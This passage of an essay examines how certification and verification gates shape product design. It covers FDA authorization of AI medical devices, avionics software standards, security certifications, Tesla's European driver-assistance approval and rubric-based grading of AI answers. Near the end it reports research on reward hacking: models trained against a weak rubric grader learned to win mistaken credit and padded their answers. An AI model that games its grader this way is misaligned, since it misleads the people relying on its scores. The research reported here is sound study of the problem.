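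### 1,430 AI devices, most of them for radiology

The FDA also regulates AI directly when a company sells it as a medical device. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analyzed all 1,430 authorizations from 1995 to 2025 on the agency's list of such devices. An updated version of a product counts separately if it needed a new authorization.

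| Period | AI devices authorized | For radiology | Radiology share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 15 | 35.7% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 118 | 62.1% |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 347 | 85.5% |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 614 | 77.5% |

The dominance of radiology, the specialty of X-rays and other scans, seems at first to be what we would expect from a gate. A developer can test software that finds lung nodules by comparing its results with radiologists' readings of stored scans. Developers have no comparable reference for testing software that helps a psychiatrist choose a treatment. The law firm Steptoe reports in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* that the FDA has not authorized any AI-enabled device for mental health.

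But this gate is very different from the one for cancer drugs. Of the 1,430 authorizations, 96.2 percent came through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The company usually doesn't have to show that patients do better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) linked only 34 of 1,357 AI devices to registered clinical trials. Three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed some trials, but the shortage is too large for that to be the main explanation.

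A gate based on similarity could steer research toward products that resemble old ones, whether or not anyone can check that they help patients. A company with another program for reading chest scans can choose among many predicates. A company with a new kind of device may find none, and must then use the more demanding De Novo route, which requires independent evidence that the device is safe and effective. Only 37 of the 1,430 authorizations came that way. Each new authorization can also serve as a predicate for later devices, so an early lead in radiology could grow.

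### Digital scans, labels and scanner makers

Radiology also had advantages unrelated to the FDA. Hospitals adopted a common digital format for medical images in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before many other specialties had comparable data. Developers could collect large numbers of scans labeled by radiologists, and finding a tumor in an image is a well-defined task. Companies that already sold scanners could add AI to them as a feature.

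Large established companies, most of them presumably makers of imaging equipment, explain at most a small part of the concentration in radiology. Radiology accounts for 93 percent of their authorizations and 72 percent of those of start-ups. Removing all the large established companies from Lee and Youn's data lowers radiology's share over the whole period only from 76.5 to 70.4 percent.

The effect of having digital images and labels is harder to separate from the effect of approval rules, because scans with known answers make a product easier both to train and to check. A developer would choose radiology whether they cared only about training costs or only about approval.

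The changes over time don't settle the question either. Radiology's share of authorizations fell by about 8 percentage points after 2022, while 510(k) remained the main route. Authorizations outside radiology tripled, from 59 to 178, and those in neurology rose from 6 to 45. Lee and Youn suggest that other specialties had accumulated better data, but they didn't measure this. They think the FDA's new procedure for approving planned software changes in advance probably didn't have much effect, because it began only in 2024.

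The most serious limitation is that the list leaves out devices that the FDA turned down and products that nobody developed because approval looked too difficult. Budish and colleagues faced a similar problem with cancer drugs, and solved it by finding cancers for which treatments could be checked faster. A comparable study of AI devices would need two specialties with equally good data but different standards of evidence. Until someone finds such a pair, the dominance of radiology is consistent with an effect of the approval gate but is weak evidence for one.

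### An insulin app that holds a conversation

The FDA has authorized at least one device that uses a large language model. On June 25, 2026, the company UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Patients with type 2 diabetes talk or type to the app, and it guides them through changes in their insulin dose.

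A doctor sets the treatment plan, a fixed algorithm calculates each dose from the plan and the patient's readings, and the language model only handles the conversation. The main danger is therefore that the model misinterprets what the patient says and gives the algorithm the wrong blood sugar reading.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces the device through the FDA's public records. The agency received UpDoc's application on September 29, 2025 and cleared the device 85 days later, on December 23. The predicate was an older program that calculates insulin doses, and the application included no clinical testing. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain such clearances, was not yet certain that the June announcement referred to this clearance, but Steptoe treats the two as the same.

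A developer can get a language model through a gate by giving the medical decision to something easier to check, as UpDoc did. This brings conversation into medicine without anyone having to certify the model's medical judgment. Steptoe expects later companies to give the model a little more of the decision with each new product. Other developers are trying different tasks. In November 2026, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced a special status for software that drafts radiology reports. The status can speed up the FDA's review but doesn't allow the company to sell the software.

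The FDA is considering a different kind of check for generative AI, which produces text or images. It doubts its usual method will work, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). A discussion paper from August 2026 instead proposes an approach modeled on the training of doctors (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). A device would first take standard tests of medical knowledge and safe behavior. It might then work on real cases without affecting patients' care, or doctors might review its answers. The FDA would accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward.

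Such a gate could help products that rely heavily on judgment, since developers could enter the market without waiting years for patients' outcomes. But developers would still need to know what counts as a good answer, and Lenz criticizes the paper for not explaining how companies should set acceptance criteria for outputs that vary. Lenz also notes that the FDA has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is explicitly neither guidance nor a proposed policy. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November.

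### Medical AI outside the gate

Much medical AI doesn't need the FDA's permission. Many doctors now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. Companies generally sell it as an administrative tool, because it records what the doctor and patient said and doesn't diagnose anyone. It can still cause harm if it writes down the wrong dose and the doctor doesn't notice.

Some software that gives medical advice is also exempt. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or certain other signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation. In new guidance in 2026, the FDA interprets these criteria more loosely. A specialist quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology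 may find opening in updated FDA guidance* said the agency would previously have regulated some risk predictions based on facts such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and warned that a faulty calculator could lead to worse treatment.

These exemptions make the FDA's list a poor guide to where medical AI research goes. A program that analyzes scans can't qualify for the decision-support exemption, but one that reads a patient's written history and advises the doctor may. Radiology could therefore make up 77.5 percent of recent authorizations but a much smaller share of the AI that hospitals use. The exemptions also give developers a reason to design products that advise a doctor rather than act alone. This is a form of leakage, in which activity moves to uses that the gate doesn't cover.

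Mental health is the clearest example. Demand is strong despite the lack of authorized products. Therapy and companionship ranked first among uses of generative AI in a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* list that Steptoe cites, and OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. ChatGPT is a general product that the FDA has never reviewed for this purpose. The review requirement may have discouraged companies from building specialized therapy software, but people still use AI for therapy.

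In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA intends not to enforce its requirement of authorization before sale for selected digital devices when patients use them within a Medicare program for chronic disease. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* lists the first four participants, two of which work on mental health. One of these, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. Illinois and Rhode Island, however, have banned AI-provided therapy, so the prospects of a company developing it now depend heavily on which government it has to satisfy.

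## What certification did to aircraft, security and vehicle software

UpDoc's insulin app shows that a gate can shape how a company builds a product as well as which product it chooses to build. Companies that write software for aircraft, security products and cars have designed with certifiers in mind for much longer.

### A thrust reverser with two conditions

Developers of airliner software generally follow DO-178C, an industry standard accepted by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that the standard sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause, from A ("Catastrophic") to E ("No Effect"). Each level has its own objectives, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells developers to satisfy all the objectives for their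 software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum for the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Much of the work is tracing. Suppose an engineer writes that the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, may deploy only on the ground and only when the pilot pulls a lever. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes how developers refine a high-level requirement like this into low-level ones detailed enough to code from directly. They then link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements,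 and must remove or explain any code that no requirement calls for.

The strictest coverage requirement, for level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. The thrust reverser has two conditions, so there are four possible tests. The last column shows what happens if the programmer writes "or" instead of "and".

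| Test | On the ground? | Lever pulled? | Should it deploy? | Does it deploy with "or"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

Level B requires only that the decision come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 4 achieve that, and the faulty code passes both. For the correct code, MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3, because tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the plane is on the ground, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the lever's position. For the faulty code, it requires tests 2, 3 and 4. Both sets include test 2, in which the faulty code deploys the reverser in flight.

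A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but MC/DC can require as few as 11 tests. NASA's software handbook recommends it where running every combination isn't practical. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many respondents called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. The survey recorded opinions rather than actual costs, but a team that has to pay to test every condition has an obvious reason to write simpler decisions and keep complicated functions out of level A.

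### A neural network with perfect coverage

A trained neural network passes the coverage test too easily. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, and its behavior depends almost entirely on the numbers learned in training. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can yield 100 percent coverage. Tracing also fails, because nobody can point to the weights that implement "recognize a runway in fog", and the requirement itself exists largely as a collection of labeled pictures.

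Regulators have responded by starting with less critical software. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if developers train it on labeled examples before installation. The FAA's early test case was a Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Both agencies want networks to stop learning before they fly. In Europe, even changing the computer a network runs on requires a new analysis of which checks to repeat.

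The standard meant to make certifying machine learning in aircraft routine is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, set up a joint committee to write it in 2019. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only assurance level C and below, and only networks that don't adapt in use. It leaves reinforcement learning for later work. At the time of the slides, a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026.

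EASA's own rules are at a similar stage. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed comments in March, but as of September it had still not answered them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular kinds of aviation. EASA (2026) also released draft guidance for consultation in June, covering reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

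The two agencies don't fully agree on what to check. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's worry that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers built the network and too little on the finished network. They also warn that separate American and European procedures could make machine learning too expensive to certify. Their employers would pay for the duplicated work, so they have an interest in giving this warning, but it is hard to dispute that doing the same work twice costs more.

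### A monitor around the network

When engineers want to use a component that they can't certify to the level they need, they commonly surround it with a small, simple program that they can certify. This program limits what the component can do. In aviation, this approach is often called run-time assurance.

In an invented version of the altitude adviser, the network controls the autopilot directly, and a few hundred lines of certified code check each of its choices. The altitude must lie between 28,000 and 39,000 feet, and the network may change it at most once every ten minutes. If a choice breaks either rule, the code discards it and looks up an altitude in a printed table. The developer applies the strictest tests to that code. The network can still choose 31,000 feet all day when 37,000 would burn less fuel, but the code blocks any order to dive below 28,000 feet.

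This works because altitude limits are much easier to state than the best altitude. It fails where the check is as hard as the task. For example, a monitor that could tell when a network had misjudged whether a camera image shows a runway would itself have to recognize runways. The monitor also needs its own source of information, since two programs that read the same broken sensor will make the same mistake. Nor can a developer assume that the monitor makes the network harmless. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a network sits inside a larger system.

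EASA applies related reasoning to tools used on the ground. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. An AI could then write flight software without being certified itself, provided the software passed the usual checks. A tool whose advice people rely on without such verification would need qualification in proportion to the risk. This gives AI laboratories a strong reason to sell aviation companies AI that writes software before they sell them AI that flies aircraft.

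### Windows 2000, OpenSSL and the certified version

Makers of security products face two main gates. One is Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced separate American, Canadian and European schemes in the 1990s. The maker writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. A licensed laboratory then examines the product against that document, and a government body issues the certificate. Evaluation levels run from 1 to 7, and a higher level means a more thorough examination of the maker's claims, which may themselves be modest.

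Microsoft released Windows 2000, for example, in February 2000 and received a level 4 certificate for it in October 2002, 32 months later. By then Windows XP had been on sale for a year. The evaluation followed a profile that assumed well-managed computers and users who were not hostile, which was not a safe assumption on the internet of 2002. The certificate covered Windows 2000 with its third service pack and one further fix. A customer who installed the next security patch was, strictly speaking, running an unevaluated version.

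FIPS 140 is a narrower standard, set by the American and Canadian governments for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and manage keys. Laboratories check that a module implements approved algorithms correctly, tests itself and protects its keys, and the two governments then review the results. The higher of the standard's four levels also require resistance to physical tampering. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive data. Validation doesn't cover the rest of the product, so a browser with a validated module can still leak passwords through a badly written form.

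OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Its developers released version 3.1.2 in August 2023 and obtained a FIPS 140 certificate for it 19 months later, in March 2025, the same month they stopped supporting the 3.1 series. However, they had put the validated code in a separate module that newer versions of the library can load. Users can therefore update the rest of the library and keep the certified module, much as an aircraft maker can replace a network and keep its monitor.

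But the certified part can contain bugs too. In December 2013, OpenSSL's developers disclosed that one of the random number generators in an earlier validated module didn't work, although the module had passed its official tests. They decided not to fix it because that would have meant changing validated code, and nobody could have been using the generator anyway. If attackers could exploit a flaw in certified code, customers would have to choose between a patched version without a certificate and a certified version with a known hole, and an agency's purchasing rules may favor the certified one. Both schemes offer shorter routes for small changes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

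The intervals of 32 and 19 months come from two well-known products and aren't averages. They also include the developers' preparation time, so the certifiers didn't cause the whole delay. Still, they show that a product can already be old when it is certified, and a leading AI model is often out of date in less than 19 months.

### Supervised driving in the United States and Europe

Europe and the United States have applied different gates to Tesla's driver assistance. In Europe, an authority must approve a car's systems before they go on sale. In the United States, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator investigates afterwards. In early 2022, after the regulator objected, Tesla recalled about 54,000 American cars to disable a feature that had let them roll slowly through stop signs on public roads.

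Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary streets while the driver watches. It has been available in the United States since the end of 2020, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. When Tesla opened its test version to more American drivers in October 2021, overseas customers who had paid thousands for the option were still waiting (Hetzner, 2021, *Tesla's overseas diehards question their faith*). The Netherlands approved the system in April 2026, more than five years after the American launch.

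That gap overstates the approval lag. RDW says it examined the system for a little over 18 months. Most of the delay came before that examination, and UN Regulation No. 171, the first international rules written for this kind of system, took effect only in September 2024. The rules didn't cover everything Tesla wanted to do, so RDW used an exemption for technologies that have no common European rules yet. As with neural networks in aviation, a developer can wait longer for a test to be written than for its result.

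Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla documented compliance with more than 400 requirements and ran over 4,500 track scenarios for the Dutch examination. RDW's staff spent more than 3,000 hours on their own tests and also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW issued that statement after a parliamentary debate in June. By then, it reported, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

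Those kilometers provide some evidence about minor crashes but almost none about deaths. At five deaths per billion kilometers, a plausible rate for a country with safe roads, we would expect only 0.12 deaths over that distance if the system made no difference. Direct evidence that the system was no deadlier than that would require about 600 million kilometers without a death. No regulator could therefore have measured the most important outcome before sale, so RDW had to rely on driving behavior and less serious events, as the FDA relies on surrogate endpoints. RDW has also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly.

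Certification changed the product Tesla sells in Europe. American drivers can choose among five modes, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", the fastest of which go over the speed limit. Just Auto reports that Tesla doesn't offer these modes in Europe and provides two speed settings instead. Tesla also now sells the system there as Tesla Assisted Driving, after regulators objected to "Full Self-Driving". The new name may make drivers less likely to overestimate the software, though it doesn't make the software drive any better.

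The rest of Europe is still deciding. Other countries can accept the Dutch approval without repeating the tests, as Slovenia did (The Next Web, *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*). This saves work, but any mistake RDW made now applies in Slovenia too. EU-wide approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. The responsible committee discussed it for 25 minutes in October but did not vote (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*). Germany's transport minister backed approval that month (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands, and a possible vote was on the agenda for the first time, for December 15 (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving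 System on December 15*).

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, considers even this too fast. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that a committee that meets in private would in effect make hands-off driving in cities the European norm, well beyond what the UN rules allow. ETSC also objects that the decision would rest on one national approval while American federal investigations of the system continue (electrive, 2026, *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain*). RDW answers comparisons with America by saying that the European software is a different version. That is fair, but then five years of American experience can't show that the European version is safe.

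The gate does not explain every difference between the two markets. Tesla is an American company and developed the system on American roads first. European countries have different signs, traffic laws and street layouts, and American courts can award much larger damages. Europe's wait may also have done less harm than it seems, because American drivers were testing and paying for the software in the meantime. If the United States had required approval too, Tesla would have had less driving data and less income from the system, and the version RDW approved in 2026 might not have existed yet.

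### Why certified designs change slowly

In all three industries, certificates apply to a particular design, so each change carries a cost that doesn't depend much on the size of the change. A simple model shows what this does to updates. Suppose each month of a team's work adds g dollars a month to the value of a product once the team ships it, and each certification costs F. Shipping every T months costs F/T per month in fees and, on average, gT/2 per month in improvements that sit finished but unused. The sum is lowest at

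T = √(2F/g)

To take invented numbers, if g is $10,000 and a release costs $5,000, the team should ship every month. If certification raises the cost of a release to $500,000, the team should ship every ten months. A hundredfold increase in cost therefore makes updates ten times less frequent, before counting the approval lag. The formula also shows why a small certified core is appealing, since the team can go back to monthly updates for whatever it can move outside the core.

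Companies also respond by seeking approval for easier conditions or by presenting a new design as a modest change to an old one. Ford and BMW won European approval for hands-off driving on motorways, where there are no pedestrians or crossings, before Tesla won it for city streets. Boeing certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to make it feel like earlier 737s, which helped airlines avoid expensive retraining. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software had met its requirements. Making small changes easier to certify can encourage a company to modify an old design in complicated ways when a new design would be safer.

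AI developers could do the same if whole systems had to pass verification before deployment. They might keep one approved model for years and add new abilities through the prompts, tools and ordinary software around it. Whether the certifier counted these additions as part of the product would then matter more than how strictly it tested the model.

### What the industries got in return

Many people in these industries would say this account leaves out the benefits of certification. Passengers can't inspect flight software, and few would board a plane if they thought the manufacturer had skipped the tests. Investigators have very rarely traced an airliner crash to code that departed from its requirements, which is the kind of error DO-178C is best at catching. The MAX crashes are evidence that engineers misjudged the hazard, but only weak evidence against the coverage tests. Flying also became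 safer because of better engines, radar, pilot training and accident investigation. No country runs a large airline industry without certification, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to certification.

Certificates can also enlarge a market. Around thirty countries recognize Common Criteria certificates, at least at the lower levels, so a company doesn't have to satisfy each government separately. Tesla gained access to several countries through one Dutch examination. In the payoff model, this raises the value V of a success and offsets some of the cost of the gate.

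The claim that certification made these markets possible is harder to accept for driver assistance. Americans were paying $99 a month for Tesla's system although no authority had approved it in advance. They could watch it drive and take over when it made a mistake. Federal agencies buy modules validated under FIPS 140 because they have to, so their purchases are weak evidence of trust.

The client with a $200,000 settlement offer is more like the airline passenger. She can't see a mistake coming or take over in time, so a credible certificate could be worth a lot to her and to whoever sells the advice. But someone would first have to write the standard, and the aviation committee has spent seven years on one that leaves out the most dangerous functions.

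## How tasks are redefined so that they can be checked

A developer that can't wait for a standard may be able to change the task so that an existing kind of check fits it. UpDoc did this by having a fixed algorithm set the insulin dose. Such changes can be harmless, but they can also remove the part of the work the customer needed most. Economists studied this problem in ordinary jobs long before AI laboratories faced it.

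### A bonus for half the job

Employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure output well and their workers would respond strongly to a bonus. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proposed that employers do this because most jobs include several tasks, and usually only some of them can be measured. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, gives teachers a reason to neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the test doesn't measure.

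Suppose a law firm employs someone to review contracts. She checks clauses against a list and thinks about whether the deal suits the client, but the firm can count only the checking. On a fixed salary she spends four hours a day on each task. When the firm offers a bonus for checking, she spends eight hours on checking and two on thinking. If an hour of checking is worth 3 to the firm and an hour of thinking is worth 6, her day is worth 36 both before and after the bonus. The firm pays more for the same value, even though she works two hours longer.

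In a simple version of the model, where every hour has a constant value, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

bonus = v_m − k × v_u

Here v_m and v_u are the values of an hour of measured work and an hour of unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours the worker drops for each measured hour she adds. The reviewer drops half an hour of thinking for each hour of checking she adds, so the best bonus is 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, even though the firm can measure her checking perfectly. If an hour of thinking were worth only 2, the best bonus would be 2. If the two tasks didn't compete for her time, k would be 0 and the firm should pay the full 3. When luck affects the measured results and the worker dislikes risk, any positive bonus should be smaller.

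A verification gate is a much stronger incentive than a bonus, because a developer that fails earns nothing from the product. The gate therefore pushes the developer's engineers to work on what the verifier checks rather than on other qualities. Just as gating can favor mathematics over legal advice, it can favor the parts of a legal product that are easier to check. A milder gate, like Connecticut's small advantage in court, should distort the work less, but it also gives developers less reason to fix problems the verifier can detect.

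A pass-or-fail gate doesn't reward exceeding the threshold, so a laboratory that passes easily can put the rest of its effort into other qualities. A published score would keep rewarding it for improving what the score measures. Customers may also notice unmeasured quality and pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers, but this helps a laboratory less because both teams would compete for the same budget.

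### Four ways to make a contract review checkable

Competent lawyers could disagree about whether a hospital should sign a 40-page contract for scheduling software. A developer that needs a certificate for an AI that reviews such contracts could make the task easier to check through codification, splitting, substitution or narrowing.

Codification means writing down a standard that experts already share. Most lawyers would agree that the hospital needs to know when the contract renews, what the supplier would owe if it lost patient data, and how the hospital would get its records back. A verifier could test whether the AI finds these terms in 500 contracts that lawyers have marked up. The customer loses little, since a careful lawyer would look for the same things.

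With splitting, the developer separates the checkable part of the task from the part that needs a person. The AI extracts every deadline and payment limit, a program confirms that each one appears in the contract, and a lawyer decides whether a $2 million limit is enough. The hospital still gets a judgment, but it pays the lawyer's usual hourly rate for it. The lawyer may also start to read only the extracted terms and miss a problem elsewhere in the contract.

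Substitution replaces the goal with a proxy. For an AI that reviews a hospital's contracts, the developer might count how many problems it flags, or how often it flags the clauses that lawyers changed in past contracts. By the first measure, a review with sixty trivial warnings scores higher than one that identifies only the clause that could bankrupt the hospital. Surrogate endpoints in drug trials are also proxies, and some work well because researchers have linked them to patients' outcomes.

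A developer can also narrow the product's stated purpose without changing the AI. For example, it can sell the product as a "clause finder" and say in the terms of use that the product gives no advice on signing contracts. The product may then pass an easier gate or avoid the gate altogether, as medical note-taking software does. A hospital manager may still sign a contract because the clause finder reported no problems.

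### Turning "without undue delay" into logic

Developers often combine these moves when they translate a written policy into rules that a computer can check. Suppose the contract requires the supplier to report a data breach "without undue delay and within 72 hours". If d is the hour when the supplier discovers the breach and r is the hour when it reports it, the second requirement becomes

r − d ≤ 72

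A computer can instantly check whether a supplier met the 72-hour deadline, but "without undue delay" gives it no number to check. If the translator leaves that phrase out, a supplier that always waits 71 hours will pass, and the rule becomes a proxy for promptness. The translator could instead split the task and have a person decide in each case whether the delay was undue, or replace the phrase with "within 24 hours". The replacement is codification if lawyers already read the phrase that way, but otherwise it creates a new obligation.

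In the 1980s, researchers at Imperial College London wrote much of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. Rules about birthplace and parentage suited this method. But the Act also requires applicants for naturalization to be "of good character", and the program can't continue until someone decides whether they are.

Language models have made translating written rules into formal logic less work. Amazon sells a tool that turns a company's written policy into logical rules, translates a chatbot's answer into the same form and checks whether the two are consistent. The consistency check is very reliable, but language models do the translating, and a mistranslated rule can produce a wrong verdict that looks like a proof. How much meaning a policy loses in translation probably depends on its subject. A refund policy is mostly dates and amounts, so it should lose less than a code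 of conduct, which depends on words like "respectful".

### Rubrics for medical advice

Where logic is too rigid, developers use a rubric, a list of separately gradable criteria that replaces an overall judgment of quality. OpenAI's HealthBench, a prominent example, tests how well models answer health questions. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. A criterion might require the answer to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. A language model then checks each answer against the criteria.

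The same lists can serve as rewards in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a good reference answer as a guide. In the simplest version, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Suppose the rubric for the hospital's contract has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is noticing that the hospital's own liability is unlimited. A review that misses this but meets the other three criteria scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 66 percent.

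Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the grader read the rubric and then gave a single overall grade, so the best method left some judgment to the grader. In one experiment, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward and tested each version on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations.

| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
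| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The rubrics that AI wrote from reference answers did about as well as the physicians' rubrics. But a rubric written without a reference answer was barely better than giving the grader a reference answer and no rubric. Much of the benefit seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, and the rubric adds about four points. The test also favors the method, since HealthBench is itself a collection of rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the main tests.

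A later study from the same company, Scale AI, gives reason to doubt that grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had three stronger models regrade its answers. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to mark as satisfied and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. During training, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. It also rose in medicine when they trained larger models.

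The grader's recurring mistakes were to give full credit to answers that met only part of a requirement, only implied the required point, or made a related but different point. In the contract example, it might accept "the supplier's liability is limited" when the criterion requires the review to say that the limit excludes data breaches. A model can learn to give such answers without intending to deceive, because training reinforces any answer that earns credit, even if the grader gave the credit by mistake.

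With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, and it didn't rise during training. Training with the weaker grader still improved the model's HealthBench score. The score rose at first, then lost only a quarter of its largest gain by the end of training.

A better grader can't add criteria that the rubric's author left out. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave strong AI judges the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answers, but without it they preferred the answers the model gave before this training. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, so a model can score well by mentioning as much as possible. Mahmoud and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis because their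 evidence is only correlational.

Other researchers have tried to repair the method. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives every case 30 criteria and requires an answer to meet a minimum share of them, so strength on some points can't fully compensate for failure on others, as it can in HealthBench. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a training method, hides a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model never trains on the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and fixes them before training begins.

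A gate that used rubrics would also have to specify the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that one open model, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another about whether answers met HealthBench's most general criteria. The scores were 0.698 and 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement. But Gemma graded those criteria more strictly than HealthBench's original grader did, and it graded the criteria written for particular conversations more leniently. A developer could therefore pass with one grader and fail with the other, although both were about as reliable as a doctor.

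Rubrics can improve checking in formal fields too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalize bad steps in a math solution even when the final answer is right. A lucky guess then scores lower than sound reasoning, which brings the check closer to what mathematicians want.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers would accept

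Programmers can check their work automatically with less effort than any other large profession, so software is a good place to measure what such checks miss. *Research Update* (2025), a study of 18 tasks by the research group METR, found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of weak tests, bad formatting or poor design. A larger study followed in March 2026.

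METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes to their projects. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code by running tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them.

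METR treated that 68 percent as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the AI's approval rate was about 24 percentage points below its test score, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for models of late 2026. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after criticism. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

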